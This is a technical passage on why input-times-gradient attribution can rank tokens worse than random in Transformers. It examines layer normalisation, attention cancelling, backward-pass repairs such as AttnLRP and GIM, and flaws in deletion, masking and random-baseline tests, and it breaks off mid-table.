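Transformers have a more specific problem. They repeatedly apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation:

y = (v − mean(v)) / √(Var(v) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If it is negligible, doubling v doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so y stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from y. Writing f(v) for the network's output, this means that f(αv) = f(v) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

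v₁·∂f/∂v₁ + … + v_d·∂f/∂v_d = v · g = 0

The left side is the input-times-gradient score of the whole vector. It is zero however much the network relies on that vector.

BERT builds the vector for each token by adding a word vector w, a position vector p and a segment vector s, which marks the first or second text of a pair. It then normalises the sum. All three vectors have the same gradient g because they enter the network only through their sum, and therefore

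w · g = −(p · g + s · g)

The word's score equals minus the sum of its position and segment scores. If the position's score is positive and the segment's is zero, the word's score must be negative, even if both the word and its position raised the output.

A simplified two-dimensional example shows how this happens. It leaves out the segment vector and the subtraction of the mean, and divides the vector by its length. The output is the first coordinate of the result, f = v₁/√(v₁² + v₂²).

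| Part | Vector | Output from this part alone | Input times gradient | Same, with the length held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (3, −4) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Word | (1, 7) | 0.14 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sum | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The gradient at (4, 3) is (0.072, −0.096). Adding the word raises the output from 0.60 to 0.80, but its score is −0.60. The score is negative because the word has turned the vector past the direction that gives the highest output, so a little more of the word would lower the output. If the two vectors swapped roles, the word would be (3, −4) and its score would be +0.60, although the sum and output would be the same.

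The derivation depends on where the software takes the gradient:

- At the word vector, before the addition, the score is minus that of the position and segment.
- At the sum, before normalisation, every token's score is zero, and ranking by it would only rank rounding errors and the effect of ε.
- After normalisation, the argument no longer applies to this step, though later layers normalise again.

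A token's score is guaranteed to be zero only if nothing bypasses the normaliser, which is also a requirement. BERT meets it because it passes on only the normalised sum. GPT-2 and Llama normalise inside each block but also carry the original embedding forward, so a token's score can be nonzero.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that the total score below the normaliser is ε/(Var(v) + ε) times the total above it, where ε is the normaliser's constant. BERT's usual ε is 10⁻¹², so with a variance of 0.001, only a billionth of the total gets through.

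This helps explain the result of Madsen and colleagues. Their network, RoBERTa, builds its input in much the same way as BERT, and their score for a word is the product w · g, so the sign of the score depends on the position vector as much as on the word. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the word goes from absent to fully present, so it measures the total effect. But scores with uninformative signs should do about as well as random ones in the deletion test, and these did worse, so something must have made wrong signs more common than right ones. Overshooting, as in the example, would do this if it is frequent in trained networks, but that is a conjecture.

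The derivation may also explain why, in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, averaged input times gradient agreed much less with annotators on BERT than the L2 version did. Normalisation makes the products cancel when they are summed, but the L2 norm squares them first, which prevents this. In the example, the word's two products are 0.07 and −0.67, and their L2 norm is 0.68. The derivation may also explain why the averaged scores predicted the network's confidence well on the convolutional network but not on BERT, where their total no longer has to follow the class score. Both explanations assume that the software took the gradient before the first normalisation.

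Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of each input's input-times-gradient scores against the output for two Transformers. One classified the sentiment of film-review sentences, and the other recognised handwritten digits divided into small patches. On the digits, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the output, which they ought to track, although the paper gives no coefficient. This result concerns whole inputs, so it does not show that the ranking within an input was wrong.

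### Cancelling and double counting in attention

Attention is the part of a Transformer that moves information between tokens. For each position, the network computes an attention score for every token it can draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the tokens' content. A token can therefore affect the output through its content or by changing the weights.

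Let a_j be the attention score of token j, s_j its weight, and g_j the slope of the output z with respect to that weight. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) write the slope with respect to the attention score as

∂z/∂a_j = s_j · Σ s_k·(g_j − g_k), summed over all other tokens k

Every term compares token j with another token, and the slopes for all the tokens add up to zero. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.5 each and their content is worth 3 and 1, so the output is 2. The slopes with respect to their attention scores are +0.5 and −0.5. The second slope is negative even though both tokens add to the output. It correctly describes the effect of a small change, since moving attention to the second token would lower the output, but it is a poor measure of what that token contributed.

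If two tokens carry the same content, g_j − g_k is zero and the slope almost vanishes. Take attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 for tokens whose content is worth 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.991. Setting one of the first two scores to zero lowers the output by only 0.009, because the softmax moves the weight to the other token. Setting both to zero lowers it by 0.324. The slope for each is 0.0045, so the ordinary gradient reflects almost none of the joint effect. The "dull" and "endless" example has the same problem, with a ReLU instead of a softmax. Edin and colleagues call this effect in attention "attention self-repair" and found it in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

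Multiplication causes a different error. The network computes each attention score by multiplying a query by a key, and both can depend on the same token. In an example from the paper, an input of 3 gives a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, so the product is 180. Setting the input to zero would remove all 180, but input times gradient estimates 360 because it counts the effect once through the query and once through the key. This error can distort rankings. The estimated contribution doubles at each such product a signal passes through, so tokens that act mainly through these products get too much weight compared with tokens whose signals bypass them.

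### Repairing the backward pass

Several methods alter only the backward pass, so the network's output is unchanged. The conservative propagation of Ali and colleagues treats the attention weights and the denominator of layer normalisation as constants, then computes input times gradient as usual. In the last column of the two-dimensional example, the length is held at 5, so the gradient is (0.2, 0). The word gets 0.20 and the position gets 0.60, which add up to the output. The word's score matches its real effect exactly only because the position vector also has length 5. Fixing the attention weights removes both the cancelling terms and the double counting in attention. But a word that matters only because it directs attention to other words gets no credit for doing so.

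To test this, they started with a text made entirely of placeholder tokens and restored the real tokens in order from highest score to lowest. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. These are five of their nine datasets. The last contains molecules, so the test adds atoms instead of words.

| Dataset | Random | Input times gradient | Attention fixed | Normaliser fixed | Both fixed |
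|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Review sentences (SST-2) | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Molecules (BACE) | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

Fixing the normaliser brings most of the improvement, as the derivation would suggest. But unrepaired input times gradient already beats random scores on all nine datasets, so scores can still rank parts usefully when their totals don't add up. In a second test, which removes the parts with the smallest absolute scores first, the unrepaired method does worse than random only on the molecules (an error of 2.06 against 1.95, where lower is better). The repaired method lowers that error to 1.61. The good result on SST-2 is hard to reconcile with Madsen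 and colleagues' bad result on the same dataset. The two studies used different networks, and one added words to an empty text while the other removed them from a full one.

AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) keeps the path through the attention weights. It holds the normaliser constant, gives each factor of a product half of the credit, and uses ordinary input times gradient for the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP is equivalent to input times gradient on a slightly rewritten network. For example, the code replaces a product a·b with ½·a·b plus a second ½·a·b that it treats as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the value.

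Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), holds the normaliser fixed, halves the gradients at products, and adds a correction for self-repair. For this correction, GIM divides the attention scores by a "temperature" of 2 in the backward pass before recomputing the softmax, which evens out the weights. In the example with attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, this raises the slope for each of the first two tokens from 0.0045 to 0.030. Multiplying each slope by its attention score and adding the results now gives 0.24 instead of 0.04, much closer to the joint effect of 0.32.

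They compared methods on up to seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with six text-classification and question-answering datasets. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's output falls after removing the highest-scored tokens, and sufficiency how far it falls when only those tokens remain. They also switched off GIM's three corrections one at a time on five of the models. Averaging their results over these five models and six datasets gives:

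| Backward pass | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input times gradient | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GIM without the temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GIM without the fixed normaliser | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The temperature correction adds little, although it addresses self-repair, the paper's main subject. Halving matters most, and without it the other two corrections do no better than ordinary input times gradient. AttnLRP uses the fixed normaliser and halving but not the temperature, and does about as well as GIM. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness is 0.72 for AttnLRP, 0.71 for GIM and 0.34 for ordinary input times gradient.

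The comparison doesn't include random scores, so it can't show whether the weakest results are below chance. One of the weakest is input times gradient's 0.00 on Gemma-2 9B with yes-or-no questions, where GIM reaches 0.43. Edin and colleagues also chose the temperature using one of the tested models on two of the six datasets, which slightly favours GIM. They acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects one factor more than the other.

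They did include a random baseline in a separate test, but that test ranks connections inside a model instead of words. The ordinary method multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, which is similar to input times gradient. It averages 0.93 over eleven combinations of model and task, against 0.27 for random rankings and 2.13 for GIM. In one combination it scores 0.26, no better than random rankings at 0.28, while GIM scores 2.02.

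Implementations of these repairs can differ, so the code is worth checking. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) writes GIM's softmax rule as a formula whose derivative includes an extra factor of ½, which the version in PyHealth, a library for medical machine learning, deliberately omits. The PyHealth version also takes the signed sum of the modified gradient over a word's coordinates without multiplying by the input, so its scores depend on the choice of axes, like the averaged gradients discussed earlier.

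### Subject-verb agreement, where the answer is known

Arras and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to isolating the backward pass. It uses about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, as in "the paintings in the hall are". The network chooses between the verb's singular and plural forms, and each method explains the difference between the raw scores of the two forms. The correct evidence is the subject, which a grammar parser identified. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject.

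| Network | Random | Gradient norm | Input times gradient | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.080 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.775 |
| BERT large | 0.080 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.277 | 0.592 | **0.262** | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.277 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.241 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.885 |

On GPT-2 small, input times gradient scores 0.015 below random. The gap is small but larger than the variation in the random baseline, which has a standard deviation of 0.004 over ten runs. A second measure, based on the rank of the first subject token, gives the same result (0.353 against 0.360).

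The comparison with AttnLRP matters more than this small shortfall. Input times gradient and AttnLRP both multiply the embedding by a gradient and sum the signed products. Only their backward rules differ, and changing them raises the result on GPT-2 small from 0.262 to 0.705. This is the best evidence that the ordinary gradient can ruin the product, even when the reduction is suitable and there is good reason to keep the sign. Using an unsigned score doesn't always fix the problem, since the gradient norm does well on BERT and GPT-2 but only slightly better than random on Llama.

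The benchmark assumes that when a network picks the right verb, it does so because of the subject. To make this more plausible, the results include only correct predictions on sentences where a noun between the subject and the verb would point to the wrong verb. The parser makes some mistakes, but they affect all methods alike. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differs between model families.

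### Llama-3.1-8B and other large language models

Jantsch and colleagues ran a deletion test, in which they replaced the embeddings of the highest-scored tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct next token. They also ran the reverse, replacing the embeddings of all the other tokens. The total below is the area under the reverse test's curve minus the area under the deletion test's curve, so higher is better. Bold marks results below random.

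| Model | Task | Random | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Completing facts | 8.56 | 8.69 | 14.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions about a passage | 1.75 | 29.15 | 61.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Film reviews | 1.49 | 1.69 | 11.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | Film reviews | −1.18 | **−18.54** | 15.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | Completing facts | 8.12 | **7.41** | 8.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Completing facts | 9.79 | **5.40** | **9.10** |
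| Mistral-7B | Completing facts | 6.71 | 11.87 | 28.42 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, input times gradient is practically at chance for facts and film reviews but far above chance for questions about a passage, where a short span contains the answer. Integrated gradients does better in every row, which fits the idea that the gradient at a single point misses much of the effect.

They also measured how far the sum of the scores was from the raw score it should equal. On 200 factual statements, the average relative error for input times gradient was 1.01, and scores that always summed to zero would have an error of 1. A total near zero is plausible for Llama, although it does not meet the conditions for an exact zero. Its first block normalises the embeddings before using them, so scaling them all up changes only their weight relative to what the blocks add.

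The large shortfall on Llama-2 is less clear evidence against input times gradient than its size suggests. Three methods that trace information through the network in other ways also did much worse than random on those reviews, with totals of −12.06, −27.77 and −42.95. Each result comes from a single run, and a network that has never seen a zero embedding may react to one unpredictably.

### Image networks, convolutional and Transformer

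If normalisation and attention were the only causes, input times gradient should work on convolutional image networks and fail on Transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compares one convolutional network, ResNet-50, with seven Transformer designs on the same 1,000 photographs. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, tests whether altering small random sets of features changes the output more when those sets have higher attribution scores.

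For input times gradient, the correlation is 0.012 on ResNet-50, −0.019 on the standard vision Transformer, and between −0.037 and 0.058 on the other six networks. The sign varies with the architecture, as it does for almost every other method, and even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation. A statistical test across the eight networks found no significant difference among the eleven methods it covered (p = 0.57). This may be because each alteration changed only 224 features of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution score first, so wrong signs in the scores cannot have caused the negative correlations.

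A clearer measure in the same study is the share of the total score that falls on the object, which would be 0.18 for a random map. Input times gradient exceeds this on all eight networks, though its score varies with the architecture. It gets 0.44 on ResNet-50, 0.29 to 0.35 on four of the Transformers, and 0.39 to 0.46 on the three designs that mix in convolutions or use a simpler form of attention without a softmax.

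### Gradient rankings of components

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares gradients with the effect of removing parts of a network. Ye trained small four-layer Transformers to reverse or sort sequences of numbers. Each had 16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks. Ye ranked these 20 components twice, first by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and then by how much accuracy fell when each component's output was replaced with its average.

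The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 over nine trainings for reversal, but 0.27 over ten for sorting, where it ranged from 0.64 to −0.18. The gradient tended to rank heads in the second layer too high and heads in the last layer too low. Ye attributes this to redundancy. On the sorting task, removing one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. This resembles self-repair in attention, where each token looks unimportant until the others are removed. However, the paper's "14×" is the ratio of the joint accuracy loss to the average loss for a single component, and removing several components would lower accuracy more than removing one even without redundancy.

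The one negative correlation, −0.18, is weak evidence of an inverted ranking because a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance with only 20 components. The experiment also measured the size of weight gradients, ignoring their sign and without multiplying by the input. It supports the general point that gradients can be a poor measure of importance when parts of a network can replace one another, but it does not test input times gradient on words or pixels.

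## The explanation from faulty tests: human rationales, masking and random baselines

The explanations so far concern faults in the attribution scores. But a result below random also depends on the standard used to judge those scores and on the random scores they are compared with, and either can be wrong.

### Evidence that people did not mark

A network may reach the right label in a different way from the people who marked the text. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to pick one of four answers to a question about a document, and it got 65.7% right. When they deleted the questions, the network still gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, compared with about 25% if the two choices were unrelated. In most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would treat the question as essential, but faithful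 scores for this network should often give it little weight and would therefore disagree with annotators.

Scores can also be plausible without being faithful. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a relative of RoBERTa to classify film-review sentences and to match human rationales. They minimised the usual classification loss plus a weighted explanation loss, which measures how far one attribution method's scores are from the human rationales. They then examined the network with other methods, including DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the layers.

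The first three columns below give the area under the ROC curve in per cent. This is the chance that a marked word outscores an unmarked one, so random scores would get 50. The last column is the network's F1 score on test sentences, also in per cent.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Input times gradient | DecompX | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Attention encouraged to match the marks | 78.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 |
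| Input times gradient encouraged to match | 44.6 | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 |
| Input times gradient forced to match | 63.9 | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 |

In the second row, attention goes from well below chance to well above it, while the other two methods barely change. Training had changed the network's top layer to reduce the explanation loss but left the layers below much as they were. In the last row, Ferreira and colleagues kept the explanation loss close to its minimum, and the scores from all three methods matched the marks more closely. This suggests that the network did rely more on the marked words, but its classification got worse. On longer film reviews, F1 fell from 91.0 to 75.8, though it varied widely between training runs. Classification probably got worse because the network normally relies on words that people don't mark, though the extra constraint may simply have made training harder.

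So agreement with human marks is weak evidence for or against faithfulness. But MAP would not fall below chance just because the network used some unmarked words. The network would have to rely less on marked words than on the rest of the text, and neither experiment shows that.

### Masked texts as unfamiliar inputs

The deletion test doesn't need human rationales, but it gives the network texts with missing words, which most classifiers never see in training. Hooker and colleagues objected that performance may fall because the input is unfamiliar. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a stronger argument, because for a given trained network, replacing the words did change the prediction.

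They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the prediction depends heavily on things like the random starting weights. Suppose BERT learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a test replaces the word with a mask token. Every comparison then uses the network's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data.

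Hase and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters by removing the same random words in five ways. Using the mask token or hiding the words from attention lowered accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Averaging the predictions over likely substitute words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best option.

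The remedy is to add a copy of each training batch with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacements. It also changed the ranking of attribution methods. The table shows how far the network's confidence fell on sentence pairs when only the top-ranked words remained, so a smaller drop is better. Anchors searches for a small set of words that almost always gives the same prediction.

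| Method | Ordinary training | Masked texts added |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary networks but loses to it on the others. Integrated gradients is far behind Anchors on the ordinary networks and nearly level with it on the others. The two columns are for different networks, so some of the change may be real, but both kinds of network learned the same task from the same texts.

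The comparison leaves out input times gradient and guided backpropagation. It does include a "random search", which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that does best on the test itself. This search beat LIME in nine of ten sufficiency comparisons, but it selects on the test, so the result doesn't show that LIME does worse than chance. Hase and colleagues also tried the plain gradient, summed over each word's coordinates with the signs kept. They moved it to the supplement because it did much worse than the other methods, as the explanation from signs would predict.

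### The choice of replacement

Which scores do best in the deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted inputs, even for a linear model, which has no trouble with unfamiliar inputs. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove that for linear models, input times gradient gives an optimal deletion order when the test replaces inputs with zero. When the test adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient gives an optimal order.

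The earlier investment example, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, shows why. Input times gradient ranks the $100,000 investment higher, while the plain gradient ranks the $1,000 one higher. The table shows the dollar change in the prediction when a test alters only the top-ranked investment.

| Alteration | Input times gradient | Plain gradient | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 105,000 | 10,000 | 57,500 |
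| Add a random amount from $0 to $1 | 0.53 | 5.00 | 2.76 |

Each method beats random on one test and does worse than random on the other, although both sets of scores are exactly right about what they measure. In a case like this, a result below random shows only that the test and the method are based on different definitions of importance, so it is not evidence against the scores.

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on the image network ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs. The deletion test's ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion test, which starts from an image made only of replacement values and restores the highest-scored pixels first, gave a steadier ranking, but 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data. Replacements that removed more information also tended to make the images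 less like the training data.

Realistic filling has a different weakness. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, an image generator will replace the snow with more snow, so the prediction will hardly change and a method that correctly marked the snow will look wrong.

Ju and colleagues go further and argue that a masking test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes one word and records the change in the model's output is leave-one-out, so it measures how closely other methods resemble leave-one-out. To demonstrate this, they made each of three methods score best on the same BERT classifier. Marg scores a word by averaging over likely substitutes, and HEDGE scores a span of text by padding out the other words. Higher scores are better in every column.

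| Method | Delete top words | Replace top words with likely ones | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

This probably explains part of leave-one-out's large lead in the deletion test by Madsen and colleagues, which masks words just as leave-one-out does. It doesn't explain why signed input times gradient did worse than random there, since the absolute version beat random under the same masking.

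Some recent papers take precautions against circular tests. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, because integrated gradients usually starts from a black image and black filling would match it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) runs its deletion and insertion tests with two kinds of replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that testing whether scores add up to the change in output is similarly circular, because methods designed to add up pass trivially.

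### Random scores with an advantage

Random scores can also win because a test removes less of the text when it uses them. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, from 0 to 1. Uniform random scores average one half, so they keep about half the text, while gradient methods give most words scores near zero and keep far less. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and input times gradient got 0.086, but random scores kept 80 words on average and input times gradient kept 19.

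Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.3. With α = 0.46 they become about 0.95, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35, which average 0.5 and stay in the same order.

After this correction, input times gradient beat random scores on sufficiency in all ten combinations of two language models and five datasets. On comprehensiveness, it still scored below random in four of the ten. The unequal number of words explains the failures on sufficiency but not those on comprehensiveness.

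The deletion results of Atanasova and colleagues have a more basic problem. They give one random result per dataset and compare all three kinds of network with it, although masking random words is unlikely to hurt three different networks equally. The numbers look as if they came from the LSTM:

- On the LSTM, none of the 27 results is worse than random.
- On film reviews, the random result has a standard deviation of 1.9 over the trainings. The methods' standard deviations are 2.0 to 5.0 on the LSTM, 4.4 to 8.5 on the CNN and 6.2 to 13.7 on BERT.

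If so, the baseline for film reviews is much too low for the other two networks. The LSTM had an F1 of only 0.57 on intact reviews, so its performance curve starts at 57, while the CNN's starts at 77 and BERT's at 86. Random baselines computed separately for the CNN and BERT would probably be well above the published 49.3, and many of their film-review results that count as worse than random might then be better than random. This is an inference from the published numbers. The tweet results are less affected because the CNN and the LSTM both start at 73 there.

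One entry may be a copying mistake. For BERT on e-SNLI, Shapley sampling and the random scores have the same area, 56.05, and the same standard deviation, 0.71. Either entry could be the copy, so the mistake could affect the baseline for the whole dataset.

The random MAP is much more reliable. It depends only on the texts and the marks, and it matches the formula for expected average precision. A faulty baseline therefore doesn't explain why averaged guided backpropagation scores below random.

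### A correlation of 0.426 from random scores

The strangest baseline is in the rationale consistency test, which correlates differences between two networks' activations with differences between their attribution scores. Random scores contain no information about either network, so their correlation should be near zero. It is in eight of the nine cases, but for the CNN on film reviews it is 0.426. The p-value implies about 2,400 comparisons, so a correlation this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Averaged input times gradient (0.331) and averaged guided backpropagation (0.373) therefore score below random there, although both correlations are positive.

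Text length might be the cause, though this is a conjecture. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. If the software adds up these differences over a text, the distance is about 100 for a 300-word review and about 400 for a 1,200-word one. If the distance between the CNN's activations also grows with length, the two distances will rise together whatever the scores are.

This would explain why the other two networks don't show the effect. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, and the average review has 835, so many reviews are cut to the same length. The LSTM's distances come from its output activation alone, so they don't grow with the length of the text. It is less clear why the CNN's random correlations are near zero on e-SNLI and tweets, where texts also vary in length, though by far fewer words. A mistake in the data is also possible. If length is the cause, it may also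 have produced the 0.331 and the 0.373, in which case they wouldn't be evidence for or against the two methods.

The baseline also matters for the negative correlations on BERT. On film reviews, averaged guided backpropagation has a correlation of −0.083, but random scores have one of −0.035. With about 1,800 comparisons, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors, even if we treat the comparisons as independent. On e-SNLI, the −0.102 for averaged input times gradient is harder to dismiss because random scores have a correlation of −0.004.

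Comparing activations unit by unit can also mislead. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the units that output 4 and 0 in one have swapped places in the other. Their activations differ by 4 on average, while a correct attribution method gives both networks identical scores. This can weaken the correlation for any method. It should matter less for pairs of trained BERT networks, which start from the same pre-trained weights.

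### Agreement between attribution methods

Some studies judge an attribution method by how well its ranking agrees with the rankings of other methods. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, trace the practice to Jain and Wallace, who compared attention weights with input times gradient and leave-one-out. The usual measure is Kendall's correlation:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

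When τ is used this way, a low value counts against the newer method, which makes sense only if the older one is right. Neely and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to test whether established methods agree with each other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, so they should agree.

| Methods compared | Dataset | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
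| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Review sentences | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | Full reviews | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | Review sentences | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | Full reviews | 0.70 | 0.11 |

On DistilBERT, even the two versions of SHAP hardly agree, so none of these methods can serve as the standard for the others. Kendall's correlation also gives unimportant words as much weight as important ones. In one sentence comparing a film to an insurance commercial, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet their average correlation was 0.01. Suppose two methods rank the same two words first in a ten-word text, in the same order, but rank the other eight in opposite orders. Then 17 of the 45 word pairs agree and 28 disagree, so τ is −0.24, although a reader who looks only at the top two words would see no difference.

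The high values on the LSTM show that methods can agree closely on some networks, and a method that disagreed with the others there would deserve a closer look. But methods that share a flaw will also agree. Neely and colleagues recommend having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task, which raises the problem of plausibility again.

None of the MAP results depends on agreement between methods. The objection does apply to Ye's experiment with small Transformers, which correlated a ranking of components by gradient size with a ranking by the effect of removing each one.

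### The same network and the same marks

Faulty tests can't explain the largest differences in the text experiments. With the same five BERT networks, e-SNLI texts and human marks, input times gradient has a MAP of 0.624 with the L2 reduction and 0.356 with the mean. If the network relied on words that people hadn't marked, or if the annotators had marked the wrong words, that would be equally true for both versions. Both start from the same products of embedding and gradient and differ only in the reduction, so the gap must come from the reduction.

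Two other results make it less likely that the L2 version does well on a fixed test only because it gives high scores to words with unusual embeddings, which annotators happen to mark. On an untrained BERT, its MAP is only 0.254, below random, so its success depends on what the network learned, in pre-training or afterwards. It also does much better than the mean in the deletion test, which uses no human marks (an area of 37.1 against 57.0, where lower is better). On e-SNLI, the words that the L2 version ranks highest therefore tend to be both the words people marked and the words BERT's predictions depend on.

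The same reply applies to the three solid MAP shortfalls of averaged guided backpropagation, since its L2 version is far above random in all three cases. It also applies to the negative rationale consistency of input times gradient on BERT with e-SNLI, which turns clearly positive with the L2 reduction. In two experiments by other researchers, a change in method also raised input times gradient from below random to above it. Madsen and colleagues ignored the sign, and Arras and colleagues changed the backward pass on GPT-2 small.

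Other results remain open to the objection:

- In the deletion test on film reviews, even the L2 versions are no better than the published random result on the CNN and BERT, and that result may belong to the LSTM.
- In the rationale consistency test on BERT with film reviews, the mean version of input times gradient is slightly ahead of the L2 version, so the comparison points the other way.
- Remove-and-retrain trains a new network for every ranking, so neither the network nor the information in the holes stays constant.
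- On Llama-2, integrated gradients did far better than input times gradient on the same texts, but the test replaced embeddings with zeros, which would favour integrated gradients if its path also started from zeros.

The comparison of L2 and mean also does not show why the mean fails, because wrong signs, cancellation within a word and layer normalisation can all spoil the mean while leaving the L2 norm usable.

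## Tests that detect the failure and tell the causes apart

Six tests can narrow down why a set of attribution scores does worse than random. They are listed from least to most computation, and the first three only rearrange numbers the software has already computed.

### 1. A random baseline with an interval

One way to get a random baseline is to shuffle each text's scores among its words many times, say 1,000, and recompute the measure after each shuffle. This is better than drawing new random numbers because shuffled scores have the same ties, zeros and average as the originals. In the test by Huang and Chan, uniform random scores kept more of the text, which gave them an advantage that shuffled scores would not have had. For MAP, the code can also be checked against the formula for expected average precision.

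The next step is to subtract each text's average over the shuffles from the method's result on that text. The interval for the average difference should account for chance variation from both the choice of texts and the random weights that training started from. Resampling the texts measures the variation from the choice of texts, and training several networks measures the variation from the starting weights. With five networks, a 95% interval for their average extends about 1.24 standard deviations to each side. The table applies this to three of the below-random results that Atanasova and colleagues published.

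| Averaged scores | Interval for MAP over five networks | Random MAP |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, CNN, tweets | 0.494 to 0.508 | 0.573 |
| Input times gradient, LSTM, tweets | 0.558 to 0.582 | 0.573 |
| Guided backpropagation, CNN, film reviews | 0.0735 to 0.0785 | 0.079 |

The intervals support the earlier interpretation of the two tweet results. The interval for film reviews comes close to the baseline without including it, but this interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for variation between reviews.

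A measure that runs the network, such as the deletion test, needs a separate random baseline for each network. If the interval includes the baseline, there is no inverted ranking to explain. The other tests are still worth running if a method beats random but does much worse than another version of the same method, as the averaged scores do on BERT.

### 2 and 3. Negated scores, then scores without signs

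Comparing the measurement across four versions of the scores is more informative than using any one version. The first two are the original scores and the same scores multiplied by −1. The other two remove the signs from the original scores, one by taking the absolute value of each word's mean and the other by taking the L2 norm of its values.

The earlier six-word text with two marked words shows why. Suppose the four unmarked words have weak scores with random signs. Each fault then leaves a different pattern of expected average precision:

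| Condition of the two marked words | As given | Negated | Absolute value of the mean | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and positive (no fault) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
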